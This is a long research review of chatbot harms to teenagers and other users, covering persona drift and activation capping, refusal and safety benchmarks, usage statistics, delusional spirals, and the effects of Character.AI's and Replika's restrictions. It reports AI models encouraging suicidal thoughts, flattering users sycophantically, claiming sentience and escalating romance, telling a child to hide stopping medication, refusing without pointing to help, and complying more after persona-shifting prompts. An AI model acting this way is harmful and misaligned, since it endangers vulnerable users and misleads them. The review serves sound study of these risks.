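The researchers first had three openly available models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each character. They averaged the activations for each character and for the model's normal behaviour as an assistant. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the assistant to get a direction, *v*, which they named the Assistant Axis. The position of any later reply on this axis is the inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, where *h* is the reply's activations. A high value means the model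 is close to its normal assistant behaviour, and a falling value indicates drift away from it.

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four types of conversation, with 100 conversations of each type and up to 15 turns in each. The models being tested stayed close to their usual assistant behaviour when helping with coding and writing. They drifted much further from it when users discussed emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or questioned the model about its consciousness. This pattern appeared in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

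The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the change from one reply to the next. This suggests that the model responds mainly to what the user has just written, so a limit on topic or role might reduce this kind of drift more than a time cap would. But the effects of content and length are hard to separate, because people often become more personal as a conversation goes on.

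Drift is not always harmful. A model playing an angel can be about as far from its usual behaviour as an assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Still, when the researchers had a model play a character and then made a harmful request, the model was more likely to comply the further it had drifted, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In a separate conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

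This offers one reason why companion chatbots might do worse in a crisis even on the same model as a general-purpose assistant, since their job is to play a character. It also suggests a remedy that leaves the conversation open. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value, τ, for the model's position on the axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

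If *v* has length 1, the minimum is 5 and a reply's position is 3, the formula adds 2 units of *v* to raise the position to 5. A reply at 7 is unchanged. This method, called activation capping, cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to change the model's persona, without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability. Capping would help less in the case of the invented fifteen-year-old, whose chatbot never wrote anything harmful.

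Newer tests suggest that a practical task may not keep a model stable. *ContextEcho (2026)* examined 23 recent models from 10 organisations during long coding sessions and found persona drift across model families, although one model hardly changed. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations may have been too short to show this drift. The drift in *ContextEcho* mainly affected models' tone and how they described themselves, so it doesn't show that long homework sessions become dangerous. A single reminder of the intended role, which a tutoring company could easily add, largely restored the usual behaviour.

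### When refusing fails a teenager

*CR4T*, a paper from Virginia Tech, argues that a refusal can be a failure, because a teenager who asks for help and reads "I can't answer that" may stop asking. Many safety tests count refusals as successes. The study gave each of four models the same 513 prompts, mostly from child-safety tests. Of the 2,052 replies, 237 were refusals and 25 were unsafe.

That ratio depends on treating refusals as failures. Many of the prompts came from tests of whether a model handles harmful requests safely, and refusing some of those requests is reasonable. Two language models acting as judges gave the replies that the researchers classed as failures a score of 3.65 out of 5 for constructive guidance before any rewriting, so many of those replies were probably more helpful than a bare refusal. The four models tested were also small and fairly old.

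Rewriting turned 177 of the 262 unsafe or refusing replies into safe, useful ones, and the average score for guidance rose to 4.09. Rewriting every reply worked less well than rewriting only the problematic ones, and it made two of the four models refuse more often than before.

The argument is more persuasive when a chatbot refuses a request without pointing the user to urgent help. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT correctly refused to help a simulated teenager obtain pills for exam week, but didn't suggest speaking to an adult, calling a hotline or seeing a doctor. A content filter would probably pass that reply. SAFE-Teen would be more likely to detect the problem, because many of its criteria require the chatbot to do something, such as ask whether the teenager is in immediate danger.

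Scope limits can create the same problem. If a pupil tells a homework chatbot that she wants to die and it replies that it can discuss only algebra, it fails her by keeping to its limit. Chatbots limited to certain tasks therefore need an exception for emergencies. New York exempts chatbots that are "unable to respond" on other topics, but it is unclear whether an exempt chatbot could offer more than a hotline number.

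### What simulated users can establish

Simulation lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. They can have the same simulated teenager accept help in one copy of a conversation and decline it in another, which would be impossible with a real person. They can also test a model before its release, before it has harmed anyone.

It is harder to know whether the simulated teenagers are realistic. Clinicians rated the messages in a sample of SAFE-Teen conversations as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. A simulated user may press a request more persistently than a real teenager would, making the chatbot look worse than it is. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, by contrast, the model playing the child sometimes refused to write risky follow-up questions, which would make the test too easy. Models playing users are subject to persona drift too.

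Scoring adds more uncertainty. The model that judged the SAFE-Teen conversations matched the majority of clinicians on 91 per cent of items, but most of those items concerned whether a criterion applied. Where the model and the clinicians both rated the reply, their agreement was only 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, for instance about when asking a teenager about suicide is prudent and when it introduces a new worry.

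The failure rates do not measure how common harm is. Clinicians wrote every SAFE-Teen scenario to contain a risk, so its 24.9 per cent failure rate is not the share of teenagers' chats that go wrong. SAFE-Teen also had no comparison group of ordinary homework conversations. It provides good evidence that chatbots make serious mistakes in emotional conversations, but it does not show that limiting teenagers to schoolwork would prevent most of the harm.

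The tests also cover only a short time. Twenty exchanges is a long conversation for a test, but the simulated 14-year-old who asked the chatbot to say "I love you" had supposedly been talking to it every night for ten months, and the researchers simulated only that one conversation. The test shows that GPT-5.6 Luna would eventually say the words, but not whether a real teenager would feel less lonely that night or depend on the chatbot more a month later.

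## Chat records, surveys and case reports on where harm is found

Tests with simulated teenagers can show how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but not how often real users apply such pressure. Companies' records of real conversations can show this because they include ordinary chats as well as troubling ones. These records are weaker evidence about causes, since a man who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die may have felt the same way before he opened the app.

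### Signs of distress on ChatGPT

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

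For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and about 630,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. Adding the rows would count some people more than once.

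OpenAI warns that rare signs, such as those of psychosis, are hard to count. In an invented example, 700 users in a million show such signs, and a detector catches 80 per cent of these users but also flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, giving an estimate of about 1,560, more than double the true number.

The first two rows count people in distress, whom ChatGPT may have helped, harmed or neither. Emotional attachment is different because the attachment is to ChatGPT itself. OpenAI looks for signs close to emotional dependence, such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. If attached users write at least as many messages as other users, no more than a fifth of their messages show the attachment (0.03 ÷ 0.15). A filter that checked each message separately would therefore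 let most of their messages through.

OpenAI did not break these estimates down by subject, conversation length or age, so they can't show whether open-ended chat produces more attachment than homework help does.

The company also reported that retraining had cut unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in recent traffic. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 42 per cent fewer undesired replies than from an older model, GPT-4o. If training can remove most of the bad replies, there is less reason to end the conversations, although better replies do not prevent a user from spending three hours a night talking to the chatbot.

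### Personal conversations with Claude

Anthropic used automated tools to analyse about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). In 2.9 per cent of them, people came for emotional or psychological reasons, mostly for advice about other people or for coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 per cent.

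These figures partly reflect Anthropic's rules. Claude is for adults, and Anthropic trains it to discourage sexual and romantic role-play, so a companion chatbot's records would look very different.

Anthropic's study found that in longer conversations, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship. Supporters of New York's broad definition worry about this shift from practical help to intimacy, but Anthropic gives no rate for it. People's language also became slightly more positive as they talked. This is mildly reassuring, though people often begin by describing a problem, so their first messages are likely to be the gloomiest. Anthropic did not study emotional dependence or delusions.

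Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more specific harm, which they call disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation disempowers someone when it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Because a person's values seldom appear in a transcript, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation was the kind that could have this effect. A language model rated this potential from none to severe. Telling a user that he is right about a government plot against him would count as severe.

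Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The figures were 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The rate of moderate or severe potential varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | Under 8% |
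| Society and culture | 6.2% | Under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | Under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | Under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% |
| Education and career | Under 1% | 38% |
| Software development | Near 0% | 40% |

All the figures are approximate, and the paper itself gives slightly lower rates for the top three subjects. A conversation can belong to several subjects, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

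Conversations about relationships were at least eight times as likely to be flagged as those about education and careers. This is some of the best evidence that harm is concentrated in the kinds of conversation that scope limits restrict.

But part of the gap follows from how the harm is defined. Someone who lets Claude write all his code delegates as much as someone who lets it write his messages to his girlfriend, but only the second hands over a decision about his values. A study of another harm, such as pupils failing to learn because a chatbot does their homework, might rank education highest.

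Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions that they regretted or that were out of character in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to mention it.

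About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, for example a user in acute crisis. The more vulnerable, attached or dependent the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them. This suggests risk is concentrated among certain people as well as certain subjects. But the same model rated both the user's state and the potential for harm from the same transcript, so a conversation may have scored high on both just because it was dramatic.

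Distorted beliefs usually grew more elaborate as a conversation went on. Moral judgements and delegated decisions mostly followed a steadier pattern, in which the user kept coming back for another verdict or script. A cap on session length might therefore do more to limit distorted beliefs than the other two problems.

Most of the attachment was to Claude itself, and only a small part to invented characters. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and commonly as a romantic partner. People can evidently become attached to a general-purpose assistant that has no catalogue of characters, so removing such a catalogue, as Meta did for teenagers, deals with only part of the problem.

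### The rate of harm and the share of harm

A subject can have a high rate of harm and still account for little of the total, because few people discuss it. The two quantities are related as follows:

share of all cases in a category = (category's share of conversations × rate within the category) ÷ overall rate

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then measured how often Claude was sycophantic in them, for instance by agreeing that a partner was to blame after hearing one side of the story. Sycophancy is not itself harm, but these numbers can serve as an example because the arithmetic would be the same for any harm.

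Relationships made up 12 per cent of these conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of them. The overall rate was 9 per cent. In 10,000 requests for guidance, there would be:

- 1,200 about relationships, of which 300 were sycophantic;
- 8,800 about everything else, of which 600 were sycophantic.

Relationships therefore account for 300 of the 900 sycophantic conversations, or a third. A chatbot that refused all relationship questions would prevent at most those 300, and it would also turn away 900 people who would have received an answer without sycophancy.

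Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy, 38 per cent. But relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so spirituality must account for fewer than 300 of the 900. At a rate of 38 per cent, fewer than 790 of the 10,000 conversations were about spirituality. A ban on spiritual guidance would block fewer good conversations for each sycophantic one it prevented, but would prevent fewer sycophantic ones overall.

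A lawmaker needs the shares to tell how much harm a limit would leave untouched, and the rates to tell how many harmless conversations it would remove.

Anthropic chose to retrain the model instead of restricting conversations about relationships. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training.

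### Chat logs from people with delusions

Large samples of conversations show how common a problem is but little about how it develops in one person over months. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people in depth in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, using chat logs that contained 391,562 messages in total. Users or their families had supplied the logs and described the experience as psychologically harmful.

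The way the researchers found these people limits what the study can show. Some answered a survey that the researchers ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised through public announcements, social media and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers then left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or contained no evidence of delusions.

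Every log contains delusions because the researchers selected for them, so the study can't show how often chatbots lead to delusions. It also can't show that the chatbots caused these ones. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages, but the study has no comparison group, and they may be just as sycophantic with people who come to no harm.

The logs are more useful for showing what the conversations had in common. All 19 people expressed friendship or a similar bond with the chatbot, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages.

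Moore and colleagues found that after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely both to declare love and to talk longer. The researchers adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but this does not separate the two explanations.

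The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 per cent. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Topic limits might not have prevented some of these delusions. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and one user thanked the chatbot for being a "mental lab partner". A chatbot restricted to tutoring physics could still have gone along with these theories. Role limits fit these cases better, since a rule against claiming sentience or affection would have applied to nearly every log. Moore and colleagues recommend such a rule for general-purpose chatbots, and New York's law imposes a similar one for minors.

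About 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. This does not show that companion chatbots are safer, because one of the public announcements was connected with a Bloomberg feature about ChatGPT and delusions, which would attract ChatGPT users. Only four participants gave their ages, and all four were between 30 and 55, so the study is also weak evidence about teenagers.

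### Romance as a story

Users can regard romantic chat as a real relationship or as a story. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of severely attached Claude users in which more than half said explicitly that the relationship was real and not role-play. Fiction seems to be much more important on Character.AI.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI characters between April and August 2025, before the company banned open-ended chat for minors. The user who creates a character writes its description and an opening message that starts the scene. The researchers analysed 1,468 of the most popular characters, a random sample of 1,000 characters, and 2,078 Reddit posts.

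They concluded that many users wanted a plot more than a companion. In a typical romantic scenario, the character is a powerful young man and the user has a weaker position, such as his assistant. These scenarios resemble the plots of romantic fiction, except that the user plays one of the parts. Other users wanted to explore a fantasy world with no fixed limits.

A ban on romantic role-play therefore covers at least two activities. One teenager may spend an evening playing the assistant of a mafia boss, then start a different story the next day. Another may tell the same boyfriend character about her real day every night for a year. The worry about emotional dependence applies mainly to the second teenager. For the first, the more obvious concern is the content of the stories, and what she learns from those in which a violent man controls a weaker partner.

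The distinction has limits because a set scenario can still be long. Kieserman and colleagues studied what creators wrote, not the conversations that followed, so their work does not show how long the stories lasted. The most popular characters had a median of about 29 million message exchanges across all their users. The researchers also analysed 830 posts discussing self-described addiction.

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, found a similar mixture among younger users. They analysed discussions by 4,172 people on Character.AI's official Discord server. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. They used characters to manage their emotions, to experiment creatively and to work out who they were. These are committed fans, so their habits may differ from those of casual teenage users. But for these fans, a limit that removed romance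 would also take away some comfort and some creative writing.

### What teenagers and parents report

Surveys also reach teenagers outside fan communities. Kieserman and colleagues report that 72 per cent of US teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey from April and May 2025 had interacted with an AI companion. Moore and colleagues report that about 52 per cent used one regularly. They also cite a survey in which 13 per cent of US teenagers said they used generative AI for emotional support.

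These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. A boy who asks a pirate character for insults to use on his brother has interacted with a companion, but he has not sought emotional support. Blake and colleagues cite a figure of 30 per cent for young people who use companions for entertainment.

These figures show how many people a restriction would affect, but they don't measure harm. If about half of teenagers regularly use companions, a ban for all under-18s would change the habits of millions to protect a probably much smaller group.

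Parents and teenagers also describe the risks differently. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about AI companions from two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 posts from six forums for parents.

| Share of posts mentioning | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romantic or sexual interaction | 25% | 36% |
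| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The small difference on dependence means little because so few of the posts came from parents. The difference on sexual content is far too large to attribute to chance. The posters were not matched parents and children, and some teenagers' posts may only have mentioned a companion product in passing.

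Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what parents can see. A parent who reads a chat log will notice sexual messages, and one who sees a light on at two in the morning will notice the late hours. Parents tend to miss venting about a quarrel with a friend because it looks like any other chat. This is the researchers' interpretation of the posts, which they did not test, but it fits the figures well.

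It also helps to explain why public pressure may favour the wrong tool. Parents write most about sexual content, which a content filter can block. Teenagers raise dependence more than any other risk, and content filters are poor at detecting it. Teenagers most value emotional support, which a strict role limit is likely to weaken.

### Deaths, lawsuits and what they establish

Lawsuits have linked Sewell Setzer III's suicide to Character.AI and Adam Raine's to ChatGPT.

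In Setzer's case, the chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and Setzer played a character of his own. Blake and colleagues note that this fantasy role-play extended into conversations about deeply personal matters. Since one conversation can include both fiction and personal disclosure, enforcing a rule that permits one and forbids the other would require detecting the shift between them.

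The claim that the chatbot caused his death remains an allegation because his mother's lawsuit was settled before a jury could weigh the evidence. A transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of what a distressed teenager would have done without the chatbot.

The same caution applies to later claims, because lawsuits and letters from attorneys general are not court findings. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

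Some of the more solid evidence comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in August 2025 that its systems had sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general, not any one death.

Adults have died too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A limit for under-18s would not have applied to her. Her case also shows why cause and effect are hard to judge. The chatbot may have given her a reason not to tell anyone else, or she may not have told anyone else even without it.

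Case reports show that a kind of harm can happen and suggest how. They can't show how common it is, because people don't write case reports about conversations that ended well. Chat records and surveys have different gaps.

| Source | Topic | Product | Length of use | User vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimates | No breakdown | ChatGPT only | No breakdown | Counts signs of distress, not their cause |
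| Sharma and colleagues | Higher risk in personal subjects | Claude only | Sees single conversations, not months of use | Risk rises with apparent vulnerability |
| Moore and colleagues | Romance and claims of sentience are common | Mostly GPT-4o, partly through recruitment | Romantic messages precede longer conversations | Every participant showed signs of delusions |
| Kieserman and colleagues | Popular kinds of role-play, not harm | Character.AI only | Not measured | Not measured |
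| Surveys of teenagers | Reasons for use, not harm | Broad categories of product | Frequency of use | Not linked to harm in the figures above |
| Berkane and colleagues | Concerns people mention | Several products | Late-night use appears in posts | Not measured |
| Court cases and news reports | Details of single cases | Character.AI and ChatGPT | Sometimes months of use | Often severe, but cases reach the news because they are severe |

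No source here compares the same harm across companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, the comparison most needed to judge a limit on companion products.

### Companion products and Adam Raine

A limit that applies only to products sold as companions, even a ban, would not have affected Raine's access to ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose assistant. The same is true of Rottenberg and of most of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied.

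Companion products could still be more dangerous for each person who uses them. Suppose that 10 of Character.AI's 20 million users and 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million suffer severe harm in a year (the harm figures are invented). Character.AI's rate would be five times as high, at 1 in 2 million compared with 1 in 10 million, but ChatGPT would account for nine-tenths of the cases. A ban on companion products would then target the riskier service but miss most of the harm.

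This favours rules like New York's, which depend on how a chatbot behaves and not on what its maker calls it.

Broad limits on general-purpose assistants would also block harmless conversations, because most of those take place on them too. A rule that confined every teenager's ChatGPT account to homework would have prevented conversations like Raine's if the chatbot had followed it, but it would also have stopped teenagers from asking how to comfort a friend.

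Raine's death does not show which limit would have helped, either. New York's limit on memory could even interfere with a safeguard. OpenAI has said it is researching how ChatGPT can respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. That requires health information from the earlier chat, which New York restricts. People may be less likely to grow attached to a chatbot that keeps no memory between chats, but it will also have no record that a teenager who seems cheerful today talked about dying yesterday.

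## What happened when open-ended chat was taken away

Chat records can't show how people would have fared without the chatbot. Several companies have tested this by accident, by removing a kind of conversation that people were already having. These are natural experiments, in which researchers compare people before and after a change outside their control, or compare them with people the change didn't affect. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because other things may change at the same time. But these people had sought out the chatbot themselves, unlike the paid volunteers in the UK trial.

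### Bing and Replika in 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft gave early testers a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. During long conversations, it sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, after an internal code name. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and it threatened a philosophy professor. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Users could still have ten full sessions a day, but the service cleared the chatbot's context after each one. The cap applied to users of all ages.

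Microsoft's notice gives figures only for use before the cap. The "vast majority" of testers found their answers within five turns, and about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest the cap would inconvenience few people who were searching for information, but they don't show whether the strange replies stopped. After a backlash, Microsoft raised the cap within days to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By March the cap was ten turns per session and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*. If Microsoft had published the rate of bad replies under each cap, other companies would know better how long a session can safely last.

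Until February 2023, subscribers to the companion app Replika could have sexual role-play with their companions. The company removed this feature after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, and many users posted on Reddit about their grief and sense of betrayal, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026). The removal applied worldwide, to adults as well as minors. Users could still chat, but their companions now answered sexual advances with "let's change the subject".

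In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal. They proposed that users grieved because of "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion was no longer the same individual. The researchers have since compared the reaction with the one that followed OpenAI's change from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes were unpopular, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language associated with poor mental health. On both services, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

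In another study, the same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their AI companion, a pet, a car, a favourite app and other things. Users expected to mourn the companion more than any of the others except the pet. Since they were imagining the loss, their answers are better evidence of how much they valued the companion than of how they would cope without it.

Replika's limit was narrow, and it still upset people. This is evidence against the idea that graduated limits, which remove romance but keep the character, would spare teenagers the distress of a full ban. However, Reddit posts over-represent upset users, because those who were only mildly annoyed and kept chatting probably wouldn't have posted.

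### A comparison of many withdrawals

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended users' relationships with a chatbot. Safety or regulatory compliance was a reason for half of them. The researchers found active Reddit communities for 19 of the events and collected about 7.1 million posts and comments.

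They scored each day's posts for grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts. They then used the 90 days before each event to estimate what the following 14 days would have looked like without it. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked three forums that the events did not directly affect, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The estimated effect is:

effect = level observed after the event − level expected without it

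Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression rose immediately. Several outcomes were worse when the change removed features that sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

The average probably looks worse than it would for a typical limit because of how the researchers chose the events. Unless users lost the companion completely, the researchers included an event only if a negative reaction was documented, so the sample leaves out changes that users accepted calmly. The scores also describe communities, not individuals, so a rise in grief on a forum could mean that its members feel worse or that grieving people have started posting there for the first time.

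A 14-day window is also too short to judge a safety measure. If a teenager was miserable for a week and then slept better for a year, these data would show only the harm.

### Character.AI's traffic after the ban

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 is the closest natural experiment to what many lawmakers want, but the public data on it are poor. In *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones cites figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb. Character.AI's users, who were younger on average than ChatGPT's, visited 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, or nearly eight hours in total. ChatGPT's users visited 13 times a month for about 6 minutes each time, or 1.3 hours. A large fall in teenagers' use might therefore show up in Character.AI's traffic.

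DemandSage, a website that compiles business statistics, gives Similarweb's monthly totals. The daily averages in the table allow for November's being a day shorter.

| Month | Website visits | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 185.5 million | 5.98 million |
| November 2025 | 181.2 million | 6.04 million |
| December 2025 | 191.2 million | 6.17 million |
| January 2026 | 194.4 million | 6.27 million |

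Under-18s made up about 10 per cent of users when the company announced the ban. If they had visited as often as everyone else and then all left, traffic would have fallen by about 10 per cent. Instead, it rose by about 5 per cent between October and January.

Similarweb's figures don't show that the ban failed. They don't count under-18s separately, and under-18s could still visit the site to read old chats or use Stories. Adults may have visited more often, and some teenagers may have passed as adults. Teenagers may also have mostly used the mobile app, which the figures exclude.

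Later traffic is even harder to interpret because Character.AI changed its service for adults too. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users protesting advertisements, usage limits, stricter guardrails and a smaller choice of models, any of which could drive people away.

Test accounts would give a clearer answer. Before the ban, ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, used accounts that posed as children and logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health. One character told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. Repeating this test with accounts registered to minors would show whether the ban works as announced, and using accounts with false birth dates would show how easy it is to evade. No organisation appears to have published such a test. Blake and colleagues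 report that young people still gain access by giving false ages, but call this evidence anecdotal.

### Where restricted users go

Nobody has published a count of how many teenagers moved from Character.AI to another companion app. Studies of earlier withdrawals suggest that some attached users try to take the relationship elsewhere. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the researcher Banks collected accounts from 58 users. Many described the loss as a death, and they often tried to recreate the companion on another platform, according to Do and colleagues.

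Users can also move a companion to a language model on their own computer, as *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) mentions in its study of China's regulatory changes. For a minor, this could be the worst form of displacement, since a private copy may have no age check, filter or time cap. But the users who tried this doubted whether the new version was the same companion, which may discourage others from trying.

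Australia's ban on social media for under-16s is a rough comparison. On the day it began in December 2025, the video-sharing app Lemon8 became the most downloaded free app in Apple's Australian store, followed by Yope and Coverstar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alternative Social Media Apps Surge as Australia Teen Ban Starts* (2025). Restricted users, or their friends, evidently looked for alternatives, though download rankings do not show who installed an app or whether they were still using it a month later.

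Displacement can also leave users better off. Coverstar markets itself as a safer alternative to TikTok for children aged 9 to 16. The hypothetical fifteen-year-old might replace her older friend with an unfiltered companion app, ChatGPT for Teens or swimming practice. Each would reduce Character.AI's traffic equally but affect her very differently.

### Abrupt separation and the case for speed

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Character.AI's ban but warned that the weeks after it could be dangerous. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, she said that teenagers might feel that a best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that some suicidal behaviour had followed abrupt losses of this kind. She asked California's public health department to warn parents. The department did not tell KQED whether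 it would.

Before his death, Sewell Setzer became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. She later interpreted this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. His case suggests that both a strong attachment to a chatbot and a sudden end to it can be dangerous.

Some teenagers took Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat badly. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days". Such posts do not show how long the distress lasted or whether it led to any self-harm.

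Character.AI gave 27 days' notice, reduced chat time before the cut-off and offered lists of other teen forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought this was better than stopping overnight but wanted a slower reduction in chat time, help for parents and links to clinicians. Giving notice has some experimental support. In a study by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues describe, users who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than users whose interaction ended suddenly. The difference was greatest among more strongly attached users.

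The case for acting quickly is that existing harms continue during a phase-out. In ParentsTogether Action's test, characters gave dangerous advice to users who appeared to be children. Every extra week would have exposed more teenagers to such advice and given them time to become more attached. A slower phase-out is justified only if the distress it prevents outweighs the harm done in the extra weeks.

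A company can refuse open-ended chat to new teenage accounts immediately, since those users have not yet formed attachments, and reduce it gradually for teenagers who have. Jones reports that Character.AI similarly gave some young "power users" several more weeks, with an hour of open-ended chat with characters they already knew. These teenagers were probably the most at risk from a sudden stop, but they also had the heaviest exposure.

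### Accounts from teenagers who lost access

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes more fully what teenagers say they lose. The Drexel University researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They narrowed these to 9,884 by searching for keywords and giving higher scores to posts that combined signs of attachment with distress or disruption to daily life.

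The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each author was probably aged 13 to 17. A stated age counted as strong evidence, references to parents or exams as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence. After removing duplicates, posts with missing text and the shortest posts, the researchers had 5,608 posts. They used the language model to extract passages about dependence, coping and related subjects, and kept only those that matched the original text exactly. This left 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. They grouped similar passages with software, and two researchers read examples from each group and organised them into seven themes.

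The researchers inferred posters' ages from public posts alone, without contacting anyone or checking identity documents. In an evaluation of 1,000 posts, 95 per cent of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, and the model found 74 per cent of the teenage posts. Even a correct label does not verify the poster's true age. The model may miss a sixteen-year-old who never mentions school and include a nineteen-year-old who complains about exams.

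One person wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another argued that many teenagers use such apps mainly for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times, not for sexual content. A third wanted platforms to set sensible limits for younger users and block sexual material. The researchers concluded that users could support stronger protection while objecting to sudden, total restrictions, and that they wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

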